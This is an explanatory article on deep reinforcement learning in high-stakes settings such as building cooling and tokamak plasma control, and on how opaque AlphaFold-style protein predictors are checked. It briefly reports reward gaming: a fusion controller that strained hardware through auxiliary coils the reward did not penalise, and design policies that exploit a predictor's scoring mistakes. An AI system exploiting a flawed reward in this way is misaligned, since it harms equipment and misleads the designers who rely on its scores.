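# Deep reinforcement learning in high-stakes applications, and the gap in understanding how its policies decide

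## Learned policies and learned predictors

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to choose actions from rewards that score their results over time. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the rule for choosing, the estimate of future reward, or both. The idea goes back to animal psychology and Thorndike's 1911 Law of Effect, which held that actions with good outcomes tend to recur. RL owes its modern reputation to games. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (Shaheen, Badr and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's programs learned Atari games from raw screen pixels and later beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) already listed robots, self-driving cars and electricity grids as promising uses. Since then, engineers have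 used learned controllers to run the magnets of a fusion experiment, the chillers of commercial buildings, walking robots and, in part, cars on public roads.

Engineers can measure how well such a controller performs (how long the plasma holds, or how much electricity the chillers draw), but they usually cannot explain why it chose one action over another at a given moment. This is called the interpretability gap. The same gap matters far more when a system's output moves a brake than when a scientist checks the output, so it helps to know which kind of system is involved. Published reviews sometimes misclassify systems, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is a common example.

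### States, actions and rewards

Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, set out the standard vocabulary. At each decision time $t$, the learning system, or agent, observes the state $S_t$ of its environment, takes an action $A_t$ and receives a reward $R_t$, which is always a single number. The environment then moves to a new state $S_{t+1}$. In a cooling plant, the state might be a list of water temperatures plus the weather, the action a target temperature, and the reward the negative of the electricity bill. A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that maps what the system observes to the action it takes. Most methods also assume that, given the current state and action, earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next. Real plants meet that assumption only roughly, because their sensors miss some relevant information.

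The reward is the only statement of what the designers want in the basic training loop. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a consequence of this in a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. A deep RL controller learned to do its task by using auxiliary coils in a way that put heavy mechanical strain on the system. The reward did not penalise the strain. The team removed those coils from the controller's available actions and retrained it.

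A good policy has to look past the next reward. The usual target is the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Gazi and colleagues interpret it as the chance that the process continues for another step, which gives an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$. A discount factor of 0.9 therefore gives a horizon of about ten steps.

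A value function estimates this return. $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ from then on. An asterisk marks the values under the best possible policy. These satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

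Here $r(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The value of a state is the immediate reward for the best action plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the states that action might lead to. The best action is the one with the highest total, which need not be the one with the highest immediate reward.

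### A plant with two states

A controller runs a plant that is either cool or warm. At each step it can idle, which gives a reward of -1 and leaves the plant warm, or cool hard, which gives a reward of -3 and leaves the plant cool. Each step the plant spends warm reduces the reward by another 5. The discount factor is 0.9.

| State now | Action | Immediate reward | Next state | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
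| Cool | Idle | −1 | Warm | −32.5 |
| Cool | Cool hard | −3 | Cool | −30 |
| Warm | Idle | −6 | Warm | −37.5 |
| Warm | Cool hard | −8 | Cool | −35 |

From the cool state, idling has a smaller immediate penalty than cooling hard (1 instead of 3) but a worse long-term value. A controller that cools hard at every step incurs a penalty of 3 each time, which at a discount of 0.9 gives a value of −3/(1 − 0.9) = −30. Starting from warm, it incurs a penalty of 8 once and 3 at every later step, for a value of −8 + 0.9 × (−30) = −35. Idling once from cool therefore yields −1 + 0.9 × (−35) = −32.5, even if the controller acts as well as it can from then on. This is 2.5 worse than cooling hard because idling saves 2 now but adds a penalty of 5 one step later, which the discount reduces to 4.5.

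The best policy also depends heavily on the discount factor $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ were below 0.4, the later charge would be discounted to less than 2, and the best policy would be to always idle. By choosing $\gamma$, designers decide how much weight the controller gives to later consequences.

A computer can find the values without guessing the policy first. It sets every value to zero and applies the Bellman equation over and over. On the first sweep idling wins in the cool state, −1 against −3. By the second sweep the cost of being warm has entered the sum and cooling hard wins, −3.9 against −6.4. Further sweeps bring the number down towards −30. This procedure, dynamic programming, needs a full description of costs and transitions. As Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explains, RL makes do with samples: what the state was, what the controller did, what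 it cost and what came next. Q-learning, the classic method, corrects its estimate after each sample:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \Big[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \Big]$$

The bracketed term is the difference between the value estimated from the latest step and the value currently in the table, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the table's value moves toward the new estimate. Because the controller learns from samples, it has to try actions that may be bad to find out whether they are. Researchers call this exploration.

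### From a table to a network

A policy with a few hundred entries can still fit in a table. Rawat describes a Chinese budget hotel chain that used RL to set the average discount on its rooms. The system divided the booking period into ten parts, revenue per room into eleven levels and the discount into three choices, which makes at most 330 entries. The divisions were deliberately coarse because hotel managers would not act on an allocation they could not explain, and they could read this policy off a printed grid.

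Most physical systems cannot be reduced to such a small table. BCOOLER, a controller for the chillers of commercial buildings that Rawat also covers, takes in about fifty sensor readings and sets twelve quantities. With only ten levels for each reading, a table would need $10^{50}$ rows, nearly all of them for situations that no plant has ever been in. A deep network replaces the table with a function $Q(s,a;\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. It computes an estimate for any input, even one it was never trained on, because training on one situation also shifts the estimates for similar ones. Shaheen and colleagues describe two techniques that stabilized training in the deep Q-network, the design that learned to play the Atari games. One stores past experience and replays it in random order, so that the network does not train on a series of nearly identical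 situations. The other computes the training target from a copy of the network that changes more slowly, because a target that moves with every update is hard to approach.

The two-state controller cools hard because idling saves 2 but loses 4.5, a reason anyone can check. A network computes its estimates of −30 and −32.5 through layers of weighted sums, which don't provide such a reason. Each parameter contributes to the estimates for many situations, and training has adjusted it repeatedly to reduce an average error. No single parameter represents the large penalty for warm steps, and printing all the parameters would not explain the choice. A policy is opaque when people cannot trace its choices to reasons they can check, even with full access to its parameters.

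The controller is only partly opaque. BCOOLER's network has separate outputs for predicted energy use and for each of 24 constrained sensor readings, so an operator can see that the controller picked an action because its predicted energy use was the lowest among those predicted to keep the readings within their limits. But nobody can explain why the network predicted low energy use for that action, and there are several answers to what would count as an explanation. An operator also can't assume that the estimates are sound. Rawat warns that RL algorithms can settle on inferior policies without any diagnostic sign.

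### Where the experience comes from

The source of a policy's training samples affects how it can fail. Exploring is easiest in a simulator, where mistakes do no physical damage. Gazi and colleagues cite the deep RL driver that beat champion human players of the racing game *Gran Turismo*. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation and then fixed the policy, so it did not learn during races. Gazi and colleagues add that successes of this kind tend to have both a good simulator (or plentiful access to the real system) and an environment that changes little after training. A policy can fail where the simulator differs from the real system, and engineers call this difference the simulation-to-reality gap.

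Training on the real system removes that gap, but mistakes then have real consequences. The hotel chain trained this way in five Shanghai hotels in 2015. Its system took a random action one time in ten and never moved more than one discount step from the current best. A slightly wrong room price does little damage. Gazi and colleagues note that in health care, exploration can harm or burden patients or lead them to abandon treatment, and there are few chances to learn.

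The remaining option is offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from logs of past operation without trying new actions on the real system. BCOOLER's developers started this way, but then retrained the network daily on all the data collected so far, including data from its own operation. Because logs contain only the actions that were taken, a network can greatly overestimate the value of other actions.

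Even a log that contains every action may not be enough to compare policies. Rawat simulated a market in which a firm chooses discounts and today's discounts change what customers expect tomorrow, then tried to rank six pricing policies from logs alone. One log came from a firm that set discounts at random, so it contained many examples of every action. But the best policy, never discounting, spent 75 percent of its time in market conditions that rarely appeared in this log. A standard value estimator produced rankings with essentially no correlation to the true ones (−0.04). With a log of the same size from seven different past policies, the correlation rose to 0.70. These results come from one simulated market with ten repetitions, but the same mechanism applies to machines. If a plant's old controller never let it run warm, its logs don't show how it behaves when warm.

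### Prediction is not control

In all of these cases, the system's output changes what it has to respond to next. Supervised learning trains a system to reproduce known correct answers. According to Rawat, this is enough when actions do not feed back into the data, but when they do, forecasts and decisions have to be worked out together. Facebook built a version of this test into Horizon, its RL platform. Before any training, Horizon checks whether the current state helps to predict the next one and whether actions affect the features that drive reward. If not, the problem is simpler and engineers can use a simpler method.

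AlphaFold is a supervised predictor that takes a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts its three-dimensional shape. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) state that it can reach high accuracy "using only supervised learning on PDB data". The PDB, or Protein Data Bank, is a public archive of measured structures. Training reduces the error between each atom's predicted and measured positions. The developers improved accuracy further by having a first network predict the structures of about 350,000 proteins. They then trained a new network on the confident predictions alongside the measured structures, which is still supervised learning because the predictions serve as answers for the new network to match.

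Jumper and colleagues' account of how they trained AlphaFold contradicts several papers that describe it as reinforcement learning. Shaheen and colleagues write that AlphaFold prominently features reinforcement learning and receives rewards for accurate structures. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) presents it as an application of the ideas behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught player of board games, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 2D Physics-Based Object Manipulation in Clutter* (2023) cites it as evidence of deep RL's versatility. The mistake is understandable, since DeepMind developed both programs and gave them similar names, and AlphaFold does pass its output back through the network several times. But this loop only refines a single prediction, without any feedback from the protein.

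Learning from a reward differs from learning from a prediction error, even though an error with a minus sign could be called a reward. Using the word that way would make nearly all machine learning reinforcement learning, and the term would no longer distinguish anything. A reward scores the attempt the system happened to make, without indicating what a better one would have been. AlphaFold's training error is computed from a measured structure, so it indicates the direction in which every atom should move. A policy's mistakes also affect the situations it faces next. A bad prediction for one protein doesn't change the next protein, but a cooling controller that wrongly idles then has to deal with a warm plant. A run of such mistakes can lead a policy into situations unlike any in its training, which is a form of distribution shift caused by the policy itself.

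RL is also used in protein design. *ProteinZero* (2025) uses it to train a network that proposes amino-acid sequences for a target shape. ESMFold, a supervised structure predictor, predicts the shape of each sequence, and the reward combines how well that shape matches the target with an estimate of stability. *From Supervision to Exploration* (2025) finds that RL helps such networks sample high-reward designs more efficiently but reduces the variety of their designs.

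How a system learned is thus separate from what its output does, and a single program can combine different kinds of learning. AlphaGo's policy network first learned to imitate human moves through supervised learning on 30 million positions, then improved by playing against itself.

| System | How its makers trained it | What it outputs | Who or what acts on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokamak plasma controller | Deep RL in a simulator | Commands to magnetic coils | The coils' power supplies, immediately |
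| BCOOLER | Offline deep RL on plant logs, then daily retraining | Setpoints (targets such as a water temperature) and on-off switches | The building's conventional controllers |
| Google's data-centre cooling controller | Neural networks on operating data; Rawat does not count it as confirmed RL | Cooling settings | The data centre's own control system |
| Walking robots | Usually deep RL in a simulator | Joint movements | Motors |
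| Driverless cars | Largely supervised learning, with RL in parts of some systems | Forecasts of other road users and a planned path | Steering, throttle and brakes |
| AlphaChip | Deep RL | A chip layout | Engineers, through an ordinary design process |
| AlphaFold | Supervised learning | Atom positions with confidence scores | A researcher |

AlphaChip, Google's reinforcement learning program for arranging components on a chip, is a useful exception because engineers can test its layouts before anyone manufactures them. Using reinforcement learning does not by itself determine how dangerous a system's mistakes would be.

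### What makes a use high-stakes

How high the stakes are depends mainly, if not entirely, on how severe the harm from a wrong output could be, whether anyone could reverse it, how quickly it would follow, and who would bear it. Who bears the harm matters partly because of consent, since a laboratory that trusts a bad prediction chose to take that risk, while a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car did not.

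Predicting the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids takes about a minute on one graphics processor, but a wrong prediction does its harm slowly. A laboratory may waste months on a false lead. If the lead concerns a drug, the compound still has to get through bench experiments, animal studies and clinical trials before it reaches patients in ordinary care, and each stage is a chance to find the mistake. The worst outcome is grave, but most of the plausible ones are reversible and fall mainly on the people who chose to rely on the prediction. AlphaFold has made more than 200 million predictions, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, so even a small error rate means many wrong structures in circulation. That is a reason to check the predictions, and there is usually time to do so.

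A braking decision differs on every count. At 50 kilometres an hour a car covers about 14 metres each second, so it travels 21 metres before a supervisor who needs a second and a half to react can intervene. The harm can be a death, which cannot be undone, and the victim may be someone outside the car who never agreed to the risk. Braking whenever in doubt does not solve the problem, because an unnecessary hard stop risks a collision from behind.

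The stakes depend on how a network is used, so they can change while the network stays the same. If a laboratory connected a structure predictor to automated equipment that made and tested compounds without human review, it would remove some of the checks that limit the harm from a wrong structure. Cooling control falls between low and high stakes. BCOOLER acts every five minutes, most of its mistakes would mean wasted electricity or a stuffy room, and it returns control to the plant's existing rule-based controller when it finds no safe action. But one of its two test buildings contained a clinic as well as shops and restaurants, and a warm room could be more serious for a patient than for a shopper.

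## Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory takes months to years. When Jumper and colleagues published AlphaFold 2 in 2021, experimenters had measured the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences. AlphaFold 2 uses supervised learning to predict the missing shapes.

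Nobody can fully explain how the prediction network gets from a protein's sequence to its shape. But with every prediction, the network also estimates how wrong each part is likely to be. In practice, this estimate serves much of the purpose of an explanation, because it gives biologists grounds to accept one part of a structure and distrust another. This only works if the estimated error is higher where the prediction is wrong.

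### From a sequence to coordinates

AlphaFold 2 begins with a database search. Standard programs collect related sequences from other organisms and line them up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with one sequence per row and one position in the chain per column. If two residues (amino acids in the chain) touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only alongside a matching mutation in the other. Columns that change together are therefore evidence that two positions are close in space, even if they are hundreds of residues apart along the chain. The search also retrieves measured structures of a few similar proteins, if any exist.

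The network converts this material into two arrays of numbers. One describes every residue in every aligned sequence. The other, the pair representation, describes the relation between each pair of residues in the target protein. A stack of 48 processing blocks, which Jumper and colleagues call the Evoformer, updates both arrays. Each block uses evidence about alignment columns that change together to update the pair representation, which in turn affects how the network weights the alignment.

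The pairs also have to fit together geometrically. If residue A lies 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from B, and B lies 5 from C, then A and C can be at most 10 apart. The Evoformer therefore updates its representation of each pair, such as A and C, using the pairs that link both residues to a third, such as B. This makes consistent geometry easier to learn but does not guarantee it.

A second stage, the structure module, produces the coordinates. It treats each residue as a separate rigid piece with its own position and orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module moves and rotates them over several rounds. It can break the chain as it does so, which lets it adjust distant parts of the protein at the same time. The network then runs again with its own output as input, a step called recycling, for four passes in all. Finally, a conventional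 physics program corrects distracting flaws in the chemical bonds, without making the structure more accurate.

AlphaFold 2 made the most accurate predictions at CASP14, a 2020 blind test in which teams predicted structures that experimenters had solved but not yet released. Its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method; a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. On a larger set of newer structures without close relatives in the training data, its median error was 1.46 ångströms. Accuracy falls substantially when the alignment of related proteins holds fewer than about 30 sequences, and improves little beyond about 100. Jumper and colleagues suspect that the network needs the alignment to find the rough shape but not to refine it.

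### AlphaFold 3 and the systems that overtook it

Most drugs are ligands, small molecules that bind to a protein. AlphaFold 2 could not predict where they bind. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to ligands, DNA, RNA and ions. Predicting the structure of a protein together with the molecules it binds is called co-folding.

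AlphaFold 3 processes the alignment much less and passes everything through the pair representation. It also replaces the structure module with a diffusion model. During training, the developers add random noise to measured atom positions, and the network learns to recover the originals. To predict a structure, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Different starting noise can produce different structures, and each has sharp local detail even where the prediction is uncertain, so that detail is not evidence that the structure is reliable.

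Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) report in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* that AlphaFold 3 placed ligands within 2 ångströms of their measured positions in about 81 percent of cases on a standard benchmark. The best earlier method that also had to find the binding site itself did so in 38 percent. AlphaFold 3 still made basic chemical errors. In 4.4 percent of cases on that benchmark, it got the handedness of a molecule wrong even though its input included the correct form.

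Several systems outperformed AlphaFold 3 in 2026. In February, Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company spun off from Google DeepMind, announced IsoDDE, a proprietary system that more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the protein-ligand complexes least like its training data. In May, Biohub (2026), a research institute founded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, released ESMFold2, an open-source system that predicts antibody binding better than AlphaFold 3 even without an alignment of related sequences. It uses a protein language model, a network trained on about 2.8 billion sequences to predict amino acids.

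In November the start-up SimpleX released Tetra-1 Preview, which alternates between writing out its reasoning and building a structure. According to 机器之心's *语言模型推理折叠蛋白质？* (2026), it outscored AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE on unfamiliar structures and on complexes of several molecules. The developers chose different benchmarks, so these results do not fully rank the models. Biologists can read Tetra-1's reasoning, but someone would still have to test whether it matches what determined the coordinates.

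### Reading the confidence scores

The first score is the predicted local distance difference test, or pLDDT. The underlying test compares the distances between a residue and its neighbours within 15 ångströms in the true structure with those in the prediction. It averages the percentages of distances that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, so a perfect residue scores 100. The true structure of a new protein is unknown, so a small extra network learns to predict the score. Masters and colleagues give the usual interpretation, which is that a score above 70 means the backbone is probably right, although side chains may be out of place, and a score above 90 means the prediction very likely agrees closely with experiment.

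A high pLDDT guarantees little about the overall arrangement. Both halves of a protein can be correct while the angle between them is wrong. The second score, predicted aligned error (PAE), covers this case:

$$\text{PAE}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert T_i^{-1}x_j - (T_i^{\text{true}})^{-1}x_j^{\text{true}} \big\rVert$$

Here $x_j$ is the position of residue $j$, and $T_i$ is the position and orientation of residue $i$, so $T_i^{-1}x_j$ is the position of residue $j$ in the local coordinates of residue $i$. The PAE is the expected error in that position, in ångströms. Biologists read it as a square grid with one cell for each pair of residues.

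Abramson and colleagues give the example of a real complex, Protein Data Bank entry 7T82, with chains coloured pink, grey, blue and orange. The pLDDT is high for the helices and sheets inside each chain, moderate where chains meet and low at the loose ends. A biologist would therefore accept the individual chains and ignore the loose ends. The PAE grid shows which chains the prediction has placed reliably against each other. Confidence is high for pink with grey and for blue with orange, and lowest for pink with orange and pink with blue. When compared with the measured structure, the two high-confidence contacts scored above 0.7 and the two lowest-confidence ones close to 0, on a scale from 0 to 1 where anything above 0.23 counts as a success.

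The developers picked that example, but the scores also tracked accuracy in a large sample. Across 10,795 protein chains newer than AlphaFold 2's training data, Jumper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between average pLDDT and true accuracy. The best-fitting line lies almost on the diagonal, so chains with a score of 90 had an average accuracy of about 89. Individual chains scatter around that line, and the scores account for about 58 percent of the variation in accuracy.

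Vecchietti, Lee and Jung (2024), in *Recent advances in interpretable machine learning using structure-based protein representations*, count these scores among AlphaFold's "interpretable outcomes". That is fair because non-specialists can use them. But a score of 92 does not identify the contacts or related sequences that support the fold, so a biologist cannot tell from it whether the prediction would still hold if the protein were changed.

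### Where the scores warn and where they fail

Many proteins contain disordered regions, stretches with no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 draws these as long, ribbon-like loops that are easy to recognise. AlphaFold 3's diffusion model sometimes generates compact, plausible structure there instead. Abramson and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by adding predictions from an earlier AlphaFold to the training data, as examples of how disordered regions should look. The spurious structure that remains usually has a very low confidence score, which correctly marks it as unreliable. But a low score is ambiguous, because it can mean that the region has no fixed shape or that the network failed to find one.

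Proteins with more than one shape are harder to predict. Cereblon, part of the cell's machinery for marking proteins for destruction, is open on its own, and experimenters have seen it closed only with a ligand bound. AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed form both with a ligand and in all ten samples without one. This is partly because the network learns to produce structures like those in the archive, which holds static snapshots. Neither pLDDT nor PAE can indicate that a second shape exists, because both estimate the distance from a single correct answer. Some proteins switch between two entirely different folds. Masters and colleagues cite earlier research which concluded that AlphaFold predicts the second fold correctly by memorising known structures.

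If a biologist mutates a few residues in a protein, the database search will very likely return the same related sequences and templates as before. Most of the network's input is then unchanged, and so is most of its output. A mutation that wrecks the protein can therefore leave the predicted structure almost unchanged. Researchers have also found the opposite failure, in which small substitutions between similar amino acids drastically change AlphaFold 2's prediction.

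Masters and colleagues tested this on binding sites. They took CDK2, an enzyme that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP, and replaced all eleven residues whose side chains touch the ATP. They ran four co-folding models: AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They also used physics simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay in the altered site.

| Replacement for the eleven residues | Simulated chance that ATP stays bound | What the four models predicted |
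|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | ATP in its site |
| Glycine, which has almost no side chain | 0.42 | ATP in its site, in much the same pose |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | 0.00 | ATP wholly in the site for two models and biased towards it for the others |
| Residues of opposite size and polarity | 0.00 | ATP in its site, sometimes overlapping the protein's atoms |

The glycine result is weaker evidence than it looks, because ATP also stays bound 42 percent of the time in the simulation. The other two results are clear failures, because the models placed a molecule where there was no room or no attraction for it. Memorization of that one complex cannot fully explain this behavior, because three of the four models did the same with MEK1, an enzyme bound to an inhibitor in a complex that none of them had trained on.

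The confidence score was little help in detecting these errors. Masters and colleagues repeated the three alterations on 285 complexes with AlphaFold 3. Among predictions with confidence above 80, the model kept the original ligand pose in 78 percent of intact sites and 42 to 52 percent of disrupted ones.

Masters and colleagues also tried an alteration closer to ordinary medicinal chemistry, adding methyl groups one at a time to a glucose molecule in its enzyme. This test is less open to the objections that nobody designs a drug by replacing eleven residues at once and that any network does badly on inputs so unlike its training data. In the simulations, the chance of binding fell from 0.91 to 0.81 with the first methyl group and to 0.06 with the second. AlphaFold 3 moved the glucose out of its pocket only gradually. Chai-1 ejected it at the first group, which the researchers count as the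 expected response, although their own simulations suggest this was too early.

The predictions can still be useful. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* describes earlier drug screens in which AlphaFold 2 structures led to about as many new ligands as experimental structures did, and the ligands were about as good. A model can produce useful candidates without having learned the physics of binding. IsoDDE's gains on unfamiliar complexes suggest that newer systems generalise better, but a benchmark of real complexes does not test whether a system can detect a ruined binding site.

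### What probing has found

Jumper and colleagues made the first attempt to examine AlphaFold 2's internal processing. They froze its main network and trained a separate structure module to read out a shape after each of the network's 48 blocks. Four passes through the network produced 192 intermediate structures. For LmrP, a bacterial transport protein, the network reached the final shape within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a difficult protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, it rearranged parts of the structure through nearly its full depth. The intermediate structures show when the final shape emerges, but not which computations produce it.

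More recent work uses sparse autoencoders, secondary networks that re-express a model's internal numbers as a small selection from thousands of features, in the hope that each feature matches a recognisable concept. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) applied them to ESM-2, a protein language model, and found both generic features and features specific to one protein family. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) scaled the method up to the version of ESM-2 that feeds the structure predictor ESMFold.

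A language model handles sequences, however, and the folding happens later. In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on ESMFold's folding network and had a language model label 8,567 features. They found that the folding network gets most of its information about single residues from the language model, but computes the geometry between pairs of residues itself. Adding the folding network's features raised the score for detecting touching residues from 0.64 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance.

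The team also tested whether the links between features were causal. Deleting a feature changed the later feature it supposedly drives 1.42 times as much as a matched control did, a modest effect. Known biochemistry supported about 73 percent of the links. Some of the others make no chemical sense, such as one from a feature for glycine and histidine to a feature for disulfide bonds, which only cysteine can form.

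A simple linear model using features from the last block explained 84 percent of the variation in ESMFold's confidence scores but only 60 percent of the variation in its true accuracy. The features that people can now name therefore predict ESMFold's confidence better than its accuracy.

Drug designers face a further gap in understanding how models estimate the strength of ligand binding. *PairSAE* (Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) studied Boltz-2, a co-folding model that also makes these estimates, and found that 291 features account for about half of the variation in them. Most of the influential features respond to the ligand, and the team could not name them because databases hold few annotations for ligands. The whole approach is limited by this dependence on existing knowledge, and the motifs that *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*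 (2026) identifies were all already well known. A complete mechanistic explanation of why AlphaFold 2 works so well "remains unavailable", according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026).

### Reinforcement learning in protein design

Protein design reverses the prediction problem by starting from a wanted shape or function and looking for a protein that has it. Many proteins may qualify, so a reward suits the task better than a single correct label. In *Top-down design of protein architectures with reinforcement learning*, Lutz, Wang and colleagues (2023) used Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from Go programs. The search builds a protein by adding one helix or loop at a time, scores the result against the wanted architecture, and favours the choices that led to good scores. The team used it to build hollow, virus-like shells, and electron microscopy showed that they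 closely matched the designs. This is reinforcement learning, but the search keeps scores for its choices and does not need a deep network as its policy.

Reward-based tuning, the method behind ProteinZero, uses a policy that starts as a generative network already able to propose plausible sequences. Taking the reward from a structure predictor makes thousands of trials practical, but a policy that maximises a predicted score will find both sequences that merit a high score and sequences that the predictor scores highly by mistake. If designers used a co-folding model to reward ligand binding, the CDK2 results suggest that it could give a high score to a pocket that binds nothing. Developers often reduce this risk, but do not remove it, by adding a penalty for straying far from the original network.

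Much of the current progress in protein design does not involve reinforcement learning. Biohub's researchers used ESMFold2 to search for sequences that it predicts will bind a chosen target. In laboratory tests against five proteins important in cancer and immunology, 36 to 88 percent of their small binders and 15 to 29 percent of their antibody-like designs worked.

### The laboratory check and where it lapses

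Those hit rates help explain why biologists tolerate opaque predictors. Most of the antibody-like designs failed, but the failures took up some laboratory time and harmed nobody. A binding test gives the same result whether or not anyone understands the network that proposed the molecule, and researchers run the test long before a patient receives anything.

Biohub has also published an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures, far more than laboratories could ever check by measurement. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, quote biologists who welcome the atlas, but Christine Orengo of University College London cautions that the predictions will first need evaluating. Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University asks how well ESMFold2 handles proteins very different from known ones. His team found that the first ESMFold was not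 especially good at unusual structures, particularly those from soil and ocean samples, and most of the atlas comes from such samples.

Predictions that have not been checked by experiment are also used as training data. In AlphaFold 2's final training, three-quarters of the examples were predicted structures that its developers had added to the measured ones. The developers relied on a confidence score instead of experiments to judge these predictions, so a new network could learn the confident mistakes of an earlier one.

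*On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* warns that decisions at many stages of drug discovery depend on the quality of the model, and that errors can misdirect costly work. Laboratories mostly test the compounds that a predictor ranks highly, which exposes its false positives. But if the predictor wrongly rejects a good compound, nobody makes it, so the error goes undiscovered.

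## Controlling fusion plasma

A tokamak holds a ring of hydrogen plasma, hotter than the core of the Sun, inside a doughnut-shaped vacuum vessel. Magnetic coils keep the plasma off the walls, because contact would cool it and could damage the vessel. When control fails badly, the plasma collapses, which physicists call a disruption. Today's research machines can usually survive one, but Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) warn in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* that even a few disruptions could irreversibly damage the plasma-facing parts of ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France.

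Control has to be fast because the most useful plasmas are unstable. A vertically stretched plasma holds its heat better than a round one, but any slight drift up or down grows. In one experiment on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne, the growth rate was 1.4 kilohertz, so a drift would nearly triple in about 0.7 milliseconds. A human operator needs seconds to respond. Temperature and rotation inside the plasma change over tens to hundreds of milliseconds, which leaves time for slower and more elaborate controllers.

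In conventional control, engineers calculate before the experiment which coil currents should produce the target plasma shape. During the pulse, separate feedback loops correct the plasma's height, its radial position and the current flowing through it. Each is usually a PID controller, which adds corrections based on the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Another loop corrects the shape, which a program must reconstruct from magnetic readings in real time because no sensor measures it directly. These systems usually work well, but engineers must redo much of the design whenever the target shape changes.

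### One network for nineteen coils

Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced these loops with a single neural network. The network takes in 92 measurements from TCV (magnetic flux, local magnetic field and coil currents) and the target shape and current, and outputs a voltage command for each of the 19 control coils ten thousand times a second. A conventional controller still creates the plasma and hands over control at a preset time.

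The team trained the policy entirely in FGE, a simulator that calculates how the coil voltages change the currents in the coils, the vessel and the plasma. At each step, FGE determines the plasma's shape by assuming that magnetic force balances the plasma's pressure. It does not model how heat moves through the plasma. Training on the real machine, TCV, would have been impractical because it can sustain plasma for at most three seconds and then needs 15 minutes to cool, according to Google DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022).

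The training method was an actor-critic algorithm, in which the actor is the policy and the critic is a value function. Five thousand copies of the simulator ran the current policy with some randomness added to its voltages, and stored the results. The critic learned from these records, and the algorithm adjusted the actor towards actions the critic rated highly. The discount factor was 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps, or 10 milliseconds. Training usually took one to three days.

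Only the actor has to run on the tokamak, where it has 50 microseconds to produce each set of voltages. It is therefore small, with 266,280 parameters and no memory of earlier measurements. The critic has 718,337 parameters and a recurrent layer that carries information from one step to the next. This helps because a single set of readings does not fully determine the state of the plasma. A critic without a recurrent layer learned less well, even with 3.4 million parameters.

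Deploying the policy without the critic also removes information an operator might want. BCOOLER, the cooling controller, displays the energy use it predicts for an action, but the network that controls TCV outputs only voltages.

To prepare the policy for the real machine, the team added sensor noise and delays to the simulator and varied the plasma's resistance, pressure and current profile between runs. They also ended a run with a large penalty whenever the policy broke an operating limit or entered a region where they knew the simulator was inaccurate. The policy then ran on TCV without further adjustment.

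In its first test the policy raised the plasma current, stretched the plasma, moved it ten centimetres and brought it back for a safe shutdown. The average boundary error was 0.75 centimetres, within the goal of 2. Other policies held the strongly stretched plasma described above, a heated plasma in a shape proposed for ITER, and one with "negative triangularity", whose cross-section is a backwards D. Their boundary errors were between 1.3 and 1.6 centimetres. Another policy made a "snowflake", a shape with two X-points (places where the magnetic field in the cross-section vanishes) close together, which spreads exhaust heat over more of the wall. In the most unusual result, a policy held two separate plasmas, or droplets, for the full 200 milliseconds of the test. Degrave and colleagues think conventional methods could probably do this too, with much more design work.

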